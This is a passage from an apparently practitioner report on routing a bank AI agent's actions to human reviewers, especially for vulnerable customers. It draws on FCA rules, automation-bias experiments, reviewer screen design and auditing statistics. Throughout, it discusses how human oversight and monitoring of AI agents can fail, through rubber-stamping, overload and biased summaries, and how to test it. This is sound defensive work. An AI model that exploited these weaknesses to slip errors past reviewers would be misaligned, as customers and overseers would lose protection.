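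Suppose a woman manages her father's money under a power of attorney. On Friday evening his boiler breaks, and she asks the agent to move £600 from his savings to his current account to pay for the repair. The money stays in his name. The agent would complete this transfer in seconds for a customer with no flag, but his account has one, so under the flag policy the transfer waits for a reviewer. If the reviewers have gone home until Monday, he spends the weekend without heating.

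The FCA found a comparable problem at banks that used no AI agent. Some followed their standard power of attorney process rigidly, and one required a customer to visit a branch to prove their identity when this wasn't feasible. The FCA warned that such inflexibility could leave people without access to their accounts and vital funds.

A bank can compare the two cases with a simple test. Holding an action is worthwhile if:

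chance the action is wrong × harm it would cause × share of errors that reviewers catch > chance the action is right × harm from the delay

| | Suspected scam | Boiler repair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harm if it is wrong | £4,000 | £50, since the bank can move the money back |
| Share of errors caught | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from the delay if it is right | £5 | £150 |
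| Expected harm prevented | £100 | £0.125 |
| Expected harm caused | £4.75 | About £149 |

The scam hold easily does more good than harm, but the boiler hold does more than 1,000 times as much harm as good. Faster reviewers would reduce that harm, but the boiler hold would still do more harm than good even if the delay caused the family only £1 worth of worry.

Reviews will be delayed if reviewers work only office hours. An industry speaker quoted by TechRound said that 45% of enquiries came in after hours. If the same share of agents' actions did, 22,500 of the flag policy's 50,000 daily reviews would wait at least until the next day. Understaffing would also cause delays. With 500 reviewers instead of 595, the bank would fall behind by 8,000 reviews on the first day and 40,000 by the fifth.

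A long queue could also cause the bank to breach payment law. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally require a payment to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, a bank has been able to take up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. A note that a customer was recently widowed does not give the bank reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

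The bank should therefore set a maximum wait for each action that goes to a person and decide in advance what happens when that time runs out. The suspected scam payment should stay on hold for as long as the law allows. The transfer between the father's own accounts should go through. The agent should block a card that may be stolen and let a person check afterwards.

### Fairness and willingness to disclose

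Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a month for a customer, and each review takes 15 minutes, including time in the queue. Under the flag policy, a flagged customer waits five hours a month and unflagged customers don't wait. Under the flag-and-harm policy, she waits about 12 minutes a month, because only 4% of her actions go to a person. She waits just as long under the harm policy, but unflagged customers also have to wait.

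The difference matters for equality law, since many customers have a flag because of a disability. It also matters under the Consumer Duty, whose support rules prohibit firms from disadvantaging groups of customers, including those with characteristics of vulnerability. In the FCA's research, 16% of vulnerable customers reported a slow response to an enquiry, compared with 11% of other customers, and the effects of late communication included being unable to plan ahead and feelings of low self-worth. A separate queue for flagged accounts would probably widen that gap. Since a fifth of the flags are wrong, 10,000 of the flag policy's daily reviews would delay people who are no longer vulnerable.

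A supporter of flag-based review could answer that the FCA's aim is for vulnerable customers to do as well as others, rather than to be treated the same, so if the same mistake hurts them more, they need more protection from it. This is a good argument for taking extra care but a weaker one for making them wait longer, and it is strongest where the bank can put flagged customers at the front of a queue that everybody uses.

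The effect on disclosure is harder to measure. The FCA found that some customers felt discouraged from disclosing their circumstances after firms passed them between several call handlers. In the charities' interviews, the most common reason customers gave for not disclosing was fear of losing services. Neither finding is about approval queues, so the size of any effect is a guess, but it seems fairly clear that queues would discourage disclosure. If telling the bank about a bereavement makes every payment take 15 minutes longer, people will tell each other not to mention it.

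Customers who withdrew their information or never gave it would undermine any policy that depends on flags. If a quarter of the correctly flagged customers did this, the share of vulnerable customers with a flag would fall from 40% to 30%, and reviewers would see 1,200 of the 4,000 serious cases instead of 1,600. Coverage under the harm policy would hardly change. The adjustment policy could even increase disclosure, because customers who ask for large print would get it.

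### Combining harm and adjustment

The best default is to use the harm policy for approvals and the adjustment policy for service. The agent sends every customer's high-harm actions to a person for approval, and a vulnerability flag changes how the agent deals with that customer. No conduct rule requires this combination. The recommendation is based on the numbers above, and a bank with far better flags or far fewer staff could reasonably choose differently.

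A flag can affect approval by changing the harm score of a particular action. A "needs large print" flag raises the score for a switch to app-only statements but not for a card payment. A flag for early dementia should raise the score for a £5,000 payment to a new payee, however large the customer's savings. Whoever writes the scoring rules has to link each need to the actions it affects, which takes more work than writing one rule for every customer marked "vulnerable: yes".

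If 2% of the 50,000 daily actions on flagged accounts lead to a 15-minute conversation between the customer and a member of staff, the combination needs about 36 people for those conversations as well as the 95 reviewers. The total, about 131, is less than a quarter of the staff the flag policy would need.

### Rules for particular needs

These rules are suggestions, since the FCA has published no such list:

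| What the bank knows | When a person should approve | What the agent should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Someone holds a power of attorney | The request goes beyond the attorney's recorded authority, or pays the attorney | Check the authority once, record it, and stop asking for it |
| The customer was recently bereaved | The bank is about to close or freeze the dead person's account | Offer a specialist team, stop marketing, and let her ordinary payments continue |
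| Staff suspect coercion | Any change to contact details or account access, any new payee, and any large payment | Send nothing about the suspicion to a phone, email or address that the other person may see |
| The customer has a sight or hearing impairment | No more often than for anyone else, unless the action changes her format or channel | Use the format and channel she chose |

Software can do most of the checking for a power of attorney. In England and Wales, some attorneys can act alone and others must act together, and the agent can check which applies before it moves any money. A payment from the father to his daughter's own account should go to a reviewer because, as his attorney, she has a conflict of interest. She may be claiming back what she spent on his shopping, so the reviewer should be able to approve it quickly if the amounts look ordinary.

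Bereavement cases should go to a person mainly because the tasks are complicated and upsetting. The FCA cited as good practice a firm whose specialist team handled all its bereavement cases, which helped staff understand and respond to the people involved. It also found that some staff elsewhere didn't adapt their approach for acutely distressed representatives, so transferring a case to a person doesn't guarantee kind treatment.

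A widow's own payments need no extra approval, but closing her husband's account does, because the direct debits for the household's electricity and home insurance may come out of it. If the agent closes the account overnight, she may not find out that those payments have stopped until she gets a disconnection notice. A person at the bank should go through the list of payments with her before the account is closed.

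Suspected coercion is the strongest case for the flag policy, because each action can look normal by itself and it takes someone with training to see that a customer has lost control of her money over six months. The workload is also manageable. If 200 customers have this flag and each has one agent action a day, two or three reviewers can check every action.

A hold can put a customer in danger. If an abusive partner reads her phone, he will learn from an "under review" message that the bank suspects something. A reviewer may sensibly let a £30 payment through and wait for a safe chance to speak to her. The agent should never ask her to confirm her wishes through an app that he may control, because it could not tell his answer from hers.

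Banks often take "a person" to mean a phone call, which may not suit customers with sensory impairments or other health conditions. The FCA reports that at least 51% of UK adults with characteristics under all four drivers of vulnerability found customer service by phone difficult and confusing because of their health, compared with 3% of adults with no characteristics of vulnerability. A bank that automatically transfers flagged customers to a call centre would send many of them to a channel they find difficult. A deaf customer who needs to discuss a payment should get text chat or a video call with a sign-language interpreter.

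### When the customer says what she wants

A vulnerability flag is a poor guide to whether a customer wants to deal with a person. In the survey for his review, Mills sorted UK adults into four groups by their confidence in using AI and their awareness of its limits. The "cautious" group, 31% of adults, use digital services confidently but expect to be able to reach a human. Another 43% are sceptics with little confidence or trust in AI, and 19% are optimists. The remaining 7% lack confidence but tend to trust what AI tells them, and Mills considers them vulnerable to relying on it too much. The survey also found that 24% of adults said nothing would encourage them to use AI to manage their money day to day. This group was generally older and on lower incomes.

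However, other evidence suggests that some vulnerable customers may prefer to deal with AI. The Payments Association reports that vulnerable adults take up AI and digital banking tools faster than other customers. The speaker quoted by TechRound said that with AI, vulnerable customers can take as much time as they like "without any embarrassment". TheCityUK thinks that people in financial distress may prefer an anonymous AI tool to a human adviser. The industry has an interest in believing this because AI is cheaper than staff, but it fits with what is known about stigma. Someone who has hidden debts from their family may not want to explain them to a stranger on the phone.

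The bank should therefore ask the customer and record her answer as a support need. If she asks for a person, she should get one whether or not she has a flag, and the agent should pause the task unless waiting would harm her. TheCityUK also supports simple ways to opt out of AI and easy routes to a human. Mills goes further and says firms need to keep routes that are neither digital nor AI-based for customers who need them. The bank should remember the customer's request so that she doesn't have to repeat it.

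If a customer says he doesn't want to deal with a person, the bank should let him keep talking to the agent but still have staff approve the actions that need approval. A reviewer can check, without speaking to him, that the agent has picked the right card to block. If the bank suspects a scam, though, somebody does need to talk to him. Scammers often coach victims to refuse calls from the bank, so the bank should try harder to reach him if he refuses.

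Some customers may want more review than the bank would otherwise require. A man who is trying to stop gambling could ask for a person to approve any payment above £100 that he requests after 10pm. He would face the same delay as under the flag policy, but by choice. The bank should let him cancel the arrangement, though a cancellation he requests late at night probably shouldn't take effect immediately. The FCA already lists apps and features that block gambling transactions as good practice, and this check would be less restrictive. If customers chose such checks for 1% of the actions on flagged accounts, the bank would have 500 more reviews a day, enough work for about six people.

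## What a human reviewer needs in order to catch harm

A review protects the customer only if the reviewer notices the agent's mistakes. Some financial firms already rely on people to do this. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or approving customer outcomes, so most firms still have time to design the review step before they depend on it.

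### Why adding a person may change nothing

A reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes adds cost and delay but no protection. Automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine's suggestions, is much older than AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which student volunteers on a simulated flight task followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation.

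Mills warns that human oversight in retail finance is "not a simple safeguard", because it can weaken if reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. Each cause needs its own fix. For example, hiring more reviewers will not help if their screens don't show that a customer has only one card.

In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each chose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the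 fair one, even though the researchers told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A bank's reviewer could easily do the same with a doubtful card block, since the bank usually pays for any fraud it lets through, while a block can leave the customer unable to buy food. Participants could not phone an applicant or look anything up, which made the experiment artificial in an important way.

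A recommendation can also introduce a bias that the reviewer didn't have. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which 528 people in the US screened job applicants. With no AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations moderately favoured one group, participants favoured that group too.

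Human reviewers may intervene in the wrong cases. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants adjusted an algorithm's recommendations less often than almost identical ones from a person, and their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

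### What helps reviewers notice mistakes

The most encouraging evidence comes from a lending field experiment that Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The experiment varied whether loan evaluators could see the main reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Those who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases to override because they could spot reasons that contradicted each other. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu doesn't say in the interview how large the gains were.

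Explanations do not always help reviewers. ScienceBlog reports an experiment led by Maria De-Arteaga at the University of Texas, in which an AI guessed from online biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants could overrule the AI, but seeing explanations did not make their decisions better or fairer. Lu's evaluators may have done better because they knew enough about lending to tell when a reason made no sense.

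The kind of explanation also affects which mistakes people find. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a test of whether consumers could spot errors in an algorithm's credit decisions. Listing the data the algorithm had used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. The result may not carry over to trained staff, but a bank should still test its review screen with both kinds of error before relying on it.

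Simple advice can work better than detailed advice. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 loan specialists judge applications with different forms of AI help. Those who saw only whether the AI's score was above or below 50% were about 7% faster and 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. But these specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so following the AI's advice was usually right.

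Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. This suggests that bank reviewers are most useful when they can find out something the agent doesn't know, for example by phoning the customer.

Reviewers also need an easy way to disagree with the AI. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check an AI's readings of carbon emissions from tables in company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they accepted more wrong readings. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to lift a card block but only click once to keep it, she will probably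 leave too many blocks in place.

### Reviewing a card block

In action B, the agent blocks a man's only card just after £400 in benefits arrives. Suppose it did so because someone used the card for a £60 purchase in a town 90 miles from his home. The block takes effect at once, the agent texts him to ask whether the purchase was his, and the case goes to a reviewer, who should open it within 15 minutes. No regulator prescribes the steps below, which are inferred from the experiments:

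1. The reviewer sees the facts without the agent's reasons. They include the £60 purchase, his other recent purchases, any other cards or money he has, and how he prefers the bank to contact him.
2. She answers four questions about those facts.
3. She records a provisional decision.
4. She reads the agent's reasons and checks whether they fit the facts.
5. She makes her final decision and notes the fact that settled it, whether she keeps the block or lifts it.

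The four questions are:

- Does anything in his record explain the purchase?
- Can he buy food and travel tonight without this card?
- How much could a thief spend if she lifted the block?
- Has he received the text and answered it?

She has to look something up to answer each of these. She could answer "Do you agree with the agent?" without looking at anything.

Having the reviewer record her view before she reads the agent's reasons is meant to stop her from simply adopting them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. But she already knows the agent blocked the card, because only blocked cards reach her queue. The bank could add some suspicious purchases where the agent didn't block the card. This would mean more reviews, but it would also find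 some stolen cards that the agent missed.

The reviewer needs more choices than keeping or lifting the block:

| What she finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| He bought a train ticket to that town this morning | Lifts the block and tells him |
| It looks like theft, and he has no other way to pay | Keeps the block and arranges emergency cash |
| The evidence is mixed | Allows chip-and-PIN purchases up to £40 in total, and contacts him |
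| Someone else may be controlling his money | Passes the case to a specialist without mentioning the suspicion in a message |
| It is the third mistake of this kind today | Lifts the block and asks the agent's owner to investigate |

The £40 allowance is useful because it costs little when the block was right. Suppose again that 98% of blocks are right, and that a wrong one costs a customer with a low balance and no other card £450. If the reviewer lifted every block completely and each thief spent £400, the expected loss per block would be £392 (0.98 × £400), while the expected harm prevented would be £9 (0.02 × £450). If she allows only £40 with a PIN, and one thief in ten knows the PIN, the expected loss falls to £3.92 (0.98 × 0.1 × £40). If the allowance prevents 80% of the harm from a wrong block, it saves an average of £7.20 per block (0.8 × £9).

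The reviewer should contact the customer herself if the record doesn't settle the matter, or if he has no other way to pay and has not answered the text within 10 minutes. She should use the channel he prefers, unless someone changed his phone number or email address in the past few days, because that person may be the thief. If he is suspicious of her call, she should encourage him to hang up and ring the number on his card.

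If nobody has opened the case after 15 minutes, it should go to a duty manager. If he hasn't replied after an hour and the evidence is still mixed, the £40 allowance should start automatically. The rest of the block can stay until he answers.

### How much of the vulnerability record to show

The reviewer usually needs to know what the customer needs, but seldom why. When she reviews a card block, notes such as "Text, don't call" and "allow extra time to reply" are useful because without them she might treat an unanswered call as a sign that something is wrong. A diagnosis rarely helps her answer any of the four questions, and it can prejudice her. If her screen shows "early dementia", she may not believe the man when he says he made the purchase. If it shows "gambling problem", she may keep the block for his own good, although her job is to decide whether a thief has his card.

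In the Joint Research Centre's study, German professionals tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. This gives some reason to worry that a customer's diagnosis may influence the reviewer even when the agent ignores it.

The agent's wording can also bias the reviewer. If it summarises a chat as "customer seems confused", she may start from that assumption, so the agent should quote the customer instead.

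The reason a customer is vulnerable sometimes matters. If a carer uses his card with his permission, purchases in two towns on the same afternoon may be innocent. If he has dementia, he may have placed three identical orders himself, and the right response may be to call the daughter who holds his power of attorney. The bank could hide such details until the reviewer clicks to see them, and ask her to say why she needs them. The bank also needs a legal condition for showing her any health data.

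### Training, specialist teams and handover

General training on automation bias probably won't be enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong conclude from earlier research that training people out of their biases mostly fails unless it is very extensive, and that any benefit tends to be limited to the subject taught. A card-block reviewer should therefore practise on past card blocks and learn after each one whether she was right. The practice cases should include plenty of correct blocks, since Lu found that too much disagreement also does damage.

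Reviewers also need written guidance on when to overrule the agent, which participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for. One rule might be to lift the block whenever the customer's record explains the purchase. The guidance should explicitly classify leaving a man without food as a serious error, even if it saves the bank money. Managers will undo much of the benefit of this guidance if they rank reviewers by cases closed per hour.

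A specialist team should take cases that depend more on a conversation than on records, such as suspected coercion or a customer who mentions suicide. Most card blocks don't need a specialist. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, proposes adding "special case handling" to the list of roles that people play in automated decisions, and the team could have that role in a bank. *Look before you leap*, by the lenders' trade body CCTA, argues that AI can spot warning signs but that judging vulnerability still needs a person to listen and ask questions. The specialists must be able to release money and change contact details themselves, or the customer will wait in a second queue.

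Customers shouldn't have to repeat a painful disclosure when a case changes hands. The first reviewer, or the agent, should pass on a short note with:

- what the agent did, and when
- what the customer has already said, in his own words
- what he needs the bank to do differently
- what the bank has promised him, and by when
- any phone number or address that isn't safe to use.

The specialist reads the note before speaking to him. She can then say, "I've read what you told my colleague about your wife. You don't need to go through it again", and ask only for what is missing. On a phone call, the colleague should stay on the line until the specialist has taken over. If he told the agent instead, it should ask whether it may pass the details on, unless asking could put him in danger.

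### Nights and weekends

Many actions can wait for office hours. If a switch to app-only statements needs review on a Saturday night, the agent can keep the customer on paper statements until Monday. The bank needs a small night team for the few actions that can't wait, such as card blocks. That team needs the same powers as the day team and a specialist on call for coercion and other cases where someone may be in danger.

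A bank too small to have reviewers working overnight could let the £40 allowance and emergency cash start automatically, and tell the customer when a person will look at the case. It could also require stronger evidence, such as the customer's own report that the card is missing, before the agent blocks someone's only card overnight. Some thieves would steal more as a result. The bank should decide in advance how much of that loss it will accept to avoid leaving people without a way to pay.

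### Whether a second automated check would do better

A tired reviewer at 4am may catch very little and may be reluctant to annoy a manager. Software can check every block in a fraction of a second and applies the same rule to every case. It can also confirm simple facts, such as whether the customer bought a train ticket that morning, more reliably than someone scrolling through a list.

Some evidence suggests that human review can make good work worse. In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, Fuqua (2026) describes a Yale trial with more than 500 professionals in which stronger AI models produced better work, but the improvement disappeared once people reviewed it, often because they edited it back towards average. This is a blogger's account, and editing is a different task from approving a card block. The Bank of England (2026) also reported, after roundtables with banks and insurers,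 that the use of agents was challenging the idea of a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

A second check may be most useful for choosing which cases people review. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 blocks, of which 20 are wrong. The check flags 12 of the wrong blocks and mistakenly flags 5% of the 980 correct ones, so 61 cases go to reviewers. About one in five of those is a real error, compared with one in 50 among all blocks. The reviewer also knows exactly what the check flagged.

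| | Cases reviewed | Cost of reviews | Wrong blocks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every block and catch half the errors | 1,000 | £2,500 | 10 |
| People review only disputed blocks and catch 80% of the errors among them | 61 | £152.50 | About 10 |

Reviewers could spend 20 minutes on each disputed case, enough to phone the customer, and the total would still be only £610. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the check finding errors that the agent missed. If the bank uses the same AI model and data for both the agent and the check, the check will probably repeat many of the agent's mistakes. A simple rule, or a different model that is not given the agent's reasoning, is a better choice. Because a bank using this approach no longer sends every high-harm action to a person, it should first measure how many errors the check finds for each type of action.

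The need for somebody to be accountable doesn't settle who should check each action. The firm and its senior managers stay responsible for the agent, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports, whoever or whatever approved the block. A reviewer with 10 seconds per case would have no real influence on the decision, and Züger and colleagues discuss the worry that firms put such people into automated processes so that there is someone to blame.

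Human reviewers can find out things that software can't. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites a recent finding that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently because they make good use of additional information. The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) concludes from the regulator's own pilots that thorough testing of language model output needs both human experts and automated tools. Those pilots tested consumer guidance, not account actions, but the same division of work makes sense for a bank.

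Züger and colleagues cite research showing that people initially trust a decision more when a human is involved. A bank can abuse that trust, for example by telling a customer that "a member of our team checked this" when the check took four seconds. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that the central issue is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A customer whose card is blocked can do that only if they can reach someone with the power to unblock it. If a bank can afford only a back-office reviewer or a phone line staffed at night, the phone line is probably the better choice.

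## How to check that the tiers protect customers

Reviewers never see most of an agent's actions, so a bank needs another way to learn whether its tiers are failing to prevent harm to customers. The Consumer Duty already requires banks to look for such harm.

### What the Duty requires a bank to monitor

Under the binding rules in the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, a bank must regularly monitor the outcomes customers get from its products, communications and support. Among other things, it must be able to identify:

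- whether any customers have suffered harm because of something the bank did or failed to do
- whether any group of customers is getting different outcomes from another group with the same product.

The bank must be able to see any difference in outcomes between groups of customers, but it has to act only if one group's outcomes are worse. Sending flagged customers large-print letters is a difference that needs no correction. If flagged customers wait two days for a transfer that others get in seconds, the bank must find the cause and take appropriate action.

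The rule covers any group, so we infer that it could also apply to customers served by an agent and customers served by staff. Under the guidance, how often a firm should check depends on the firm, the product and the target market. We infer that quarterly figures would arrive far too late for an agent that takes 200,000 actions a day.

### What the FCA found in March 2025

For its March 2025 review, the FCA asked 29 firms how they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers, and most could not show that they did this effectively. Some had not defined a good outcome. Others measured what was easy to count, such as whether staff had followed the process on a call.

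A bank could easily repeat this mistake with its tiers by reporting that reviewers opened 98% of card blocks within 15 minutes, which measures the reviewers' speed. A better measure is how many wrongly blocked customers spent the night with no way to pay.

In the FCA's wider survey, 79% of firms used complaints data to monitor vulnerable customers, but only 49% used direct feedback from them, and 29% tracked how many took up extra support. Only 39% had a formal body overseeing these customers' outcomes. It was often unclear what result would make a firm act, and the FCA saw little evidence that firms consistently checked whether their fixes had worked.

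The FCA found similar problems in its July 2026 review. One firm had identified unclear live chats and repeated contacts, then agreed remedies that included staff training. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers from one agent to another.

### Complaint figures from January 2027

Banks will soon have to give the regulator some of this information. Under policy statement PS25/19, the FCA's *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (2025), firms must report two kinds of complaint:

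- complaints from customers whom the firm has identified as vulnerable, even if the vulnerability has nothing to do with the complaint
- complaints that relate to the firm's failure to consider or respond to a customer's vulnerability.

The legal text, the FCA's *Complaints Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026), comes into force on 31 December 2026. It requires separate figures for complaints opened and complaints closed, making four in total. The first reporting period runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027, and firms submit their figures from 1 July. After that, they report every six months. The FCA will not publish the vulnerability figures.

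The 2025 rules left these figures out of the payment services part of the return, where complaints about blocked accounts belong. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 139* (2026) announced that that part would include them too.

The FCA gives three examples in the policy statement. A complaint from a customer with a hearing impairment that a website is hard to navigate counts only as a complaint from a vulnerable customer. A complaint about overly complex language from a customer with early dementia counts under both headings. A complaint about a delay in leaving a product may count under neither if the customer was in financial hardship when he bought it but no longer is.

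The first figure is a poor measure of how well a bank treats customers. Inferred flags count as identification, so a bank that starts using a model to find vulnerable customers will report more complaints from them even if its service hasn't changed. Stale flags also inflate the number. The second figure is more useful for checking tiers, because it should include the customer whose agent switched her to app-only statements despite a note about large print.

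The return sorts complaints by product and by issue, such as delays or errors. A bank that wants to know which complaints came from an agent's action, and which tier the action was in, will have to add those labels itself. It makes sense to start on 1 January, when staff have to begin recording the new data anyway.

### Two tests before launch

No regulator prescribes the following test plan. It starts with simulated customers in a copy of the bank's systems. Staff invent both the customers and their records, so they know who is vulnerable even when the record doesn't show it. For example, one customer might have early dementia and £60,000 in savings, and another might read her statements with a magnifying glass but have no vulnerability flag on her record.

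Pairs of customers who differ in only one fact are especially useful test cases. Suppose the agent blocks two customers' cards, and only one of them has another way to pay. If both blocks get the same tier, the scoring rules don't account for the greater harm to the customer who has no other way to pay.

In the March 2025 survey, only 29% of firms said they tested how a product or service affected vulnerable customers. Simulation is a cheap way to start testing, but it includes only the problems its designers thought of. One firm in the July 2026 review used an AI tool to predict which communications would confuse customers, then compared the predictions with earlier human tests of the same material. The results mostly matched, though the firm compared only a handful of communications. A bank should also check its simulations against human results, by asking people with the relevant needs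 to try some of the tasks.

The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, which supports firms that are ready to use AI in the market. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group, according to Credit Connect's *FCA launches new AI testing initiative*. The FCA (2025) expected the programme to take about 12 months and promised an evaluation report at the end.

Next, the agent proposes actions for a period while staff do the work as usual. Staff shouldn't see the proposals before doing the work, because the experiments on reviewers suggest they would copy some of the agent's mistakes.

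Suppose the agent and the staff handle the same 10,000 requests and disagree on 300. An independent checker decides that the agent was wrong in 120 of these, the staff were wrong in 100, and either answer was acceptable in 80. The checker should also sample the 9,700 cases where the agent and staff agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

The bank should assign a tier to every proposal, as if the agent were live. If 30 of the agent's errors would have seriously hurt a customer, and 12 of those were in the tier where it acts without approval, the tiers would have let through 40% of the serious errors found. The bank can then change the scores for those actions before any customer is affected.

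The test period, before the agent changes anything, should include a month-end, several weekends and the days when benefits arrive. Because the agent hasn't changed anything yet, this test can't reveal harm that develops after an action, such as months of unread statements.

### What 300 clean audits prove

Once the agent is live, an auditor should regularly take a random sample of the actions nobody reviewed and find out what happened to each customer.

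Suppose she checks 300 actions from the lowest tier and finds no serious harm. If 1% of such actions were seriously harmful, the chance of picking 300 harmless ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of audits.)

At 100,000 low-tier actions a day, a harm rate just below 1% could still mean about 1,000 harmful actions every day. The true number could also be zero, and the bank can't tell which from the audit.

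If each audit takes ten minutes and costs £5, greater certainty gets expensive:

| Audits with no serious harm found | True rate is probably below | Harmful actions a day could still reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | £1,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | £15,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | £150,000 |

A bank could reach 3,000 audited actions by checking 300 a week for ten weeks, but it should restart the count if the agent's model or instructions change.

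The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises harm when she sees it. If she notices only half the cases, the limit for 300 clean audits doubles to about 2,000 a day. She should check some actions a month or more after they happened, since harm to a customer who can't read their statements may not be visible on the first day.

Auditing particular kinds of action is often better value than sampling all actions at random. If changes of statement format make up 2,000 of the 100,000 daily actions, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six. If the auditor instead checks 300 format changes for the same £1,500 and finds no serious harm, the upper limit on seriously harmful format changes is about 1% of 2,000, or 20 a day.

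### Flagged, unflagged and missed customers

The bank should then compare errors, delays and complaints between flagged and unflagged customers for each type of action, because the two groups may ask for different things.

Missed customers make this comparison misleading. In the example of a bank with a million customers, 80% of those with a flag were vulnerable, but so were 40% of those without one. Suppose the agent makes mistakes in 2% of actions for vulnerable customers and 1% for everyone else. The bank would see:

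- flagged customers: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 1% = 1.8%
- unflagged customers: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.4%.

The error rate for vulnerable customers is double that for others, but the bank sees a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. It would need to audit roughly 15,000 actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small. A small or undetectable difference is therefore weak evidence that the tiers treat vulnerable customers well.

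Delays are easier to compare because the bank's systems record them for every customer. Complaints are also easier to compare, but they depend on people being able to complain. In the FCA's 2024 figures, 61% of vulnerable customers felt there were suitable ways to contact their provider, compared with 72% of others. Vulnerable customers could therefore be suffering more harm even if both groups complain at the same rate.

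If each group is large enough, the bank should also split the results by why customers were flagged as vulnerable. A delay that hardly affects a customer with poor eyesight may be serious for one with £12 left until payday.

To measure what happens to vulnerable customers it hasn't flagged, the bank has to find some of them. It could contact a random sample of unflagged customers the agent recently served, ask whether the bank's messages and statements work for them, and then look at what the agent did in each case.

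Suppose the bank contacts 1,000 people and 400 reply, of whom 100 have a support need. If the agent made a harmful mistake for five of those 100 and for one of the other 300, the bank has found a serious problem and five cases to trace. People who find letters or apps difficult are less likely to reply, so the real problem may be worse.

The bank can also learn from customers who disclose a vulnerability some time after it began. If a man tells the bank in June that he has been losing his sight since January, the bank should check what the agent has done on his account since then. One small firm in the July 2026 review already used missed vulnerability flags as a trigger for action.

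### Signs that a tier is wrong

When one of these signs appears, the bank should investigate before changing a tier, because each sign has at least two plausible causes.

| Sign | Likely cause | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything | They have stopped checking, or the actions are safe enough for a lower tier | Add known errors to the queue |
| The queue keeps growing | The tier includes too many harmless actions, or the bank has too few reviewers | Count how many reviews change the result |
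| Fewer customers disclose a need | Disclosure brings delays, or the support menu has become harder to find | Compare waiting times, and ask customers |
| Complaints gather in the lowest tier | The harm score for one type of action is too low, or a support need isn't reaching the agent | Compare complaint rates by type of action |

A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching mistakes. Suppose they approve 99.9% of proposed actions. If 0.1% of the actions are wrong, perfect reviewers would approve the same share. If 2% are wrong, perfect reviewers would approve only 98%, so these reviewers are stopping at most one mistake in 20. The bank can distinguish the two cases by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. These errors should involve invented customers, so that a missed one hurts nobody.

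If fewer customers disclose vulnerabilities, the bank should respond quickly, because most vulnerable customers already say nothing. Complaints in the lowest tier are harder to interpret, because that tier handles most of the actions and so will usually produce most of the complaints. A stronger warning would be one type of action drawing far more than its share of complaints, for example if format changes were only 2% of actions but accounted for 40 out of 50 complaints.

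The bank should decide in advance what level of each sign triggers an investigation, and write down why. In July 2026 the FCA found that many firms had thresholds but could not clearly explain how those thresholds indicated good or poor outcomes.

### Who can change a tier

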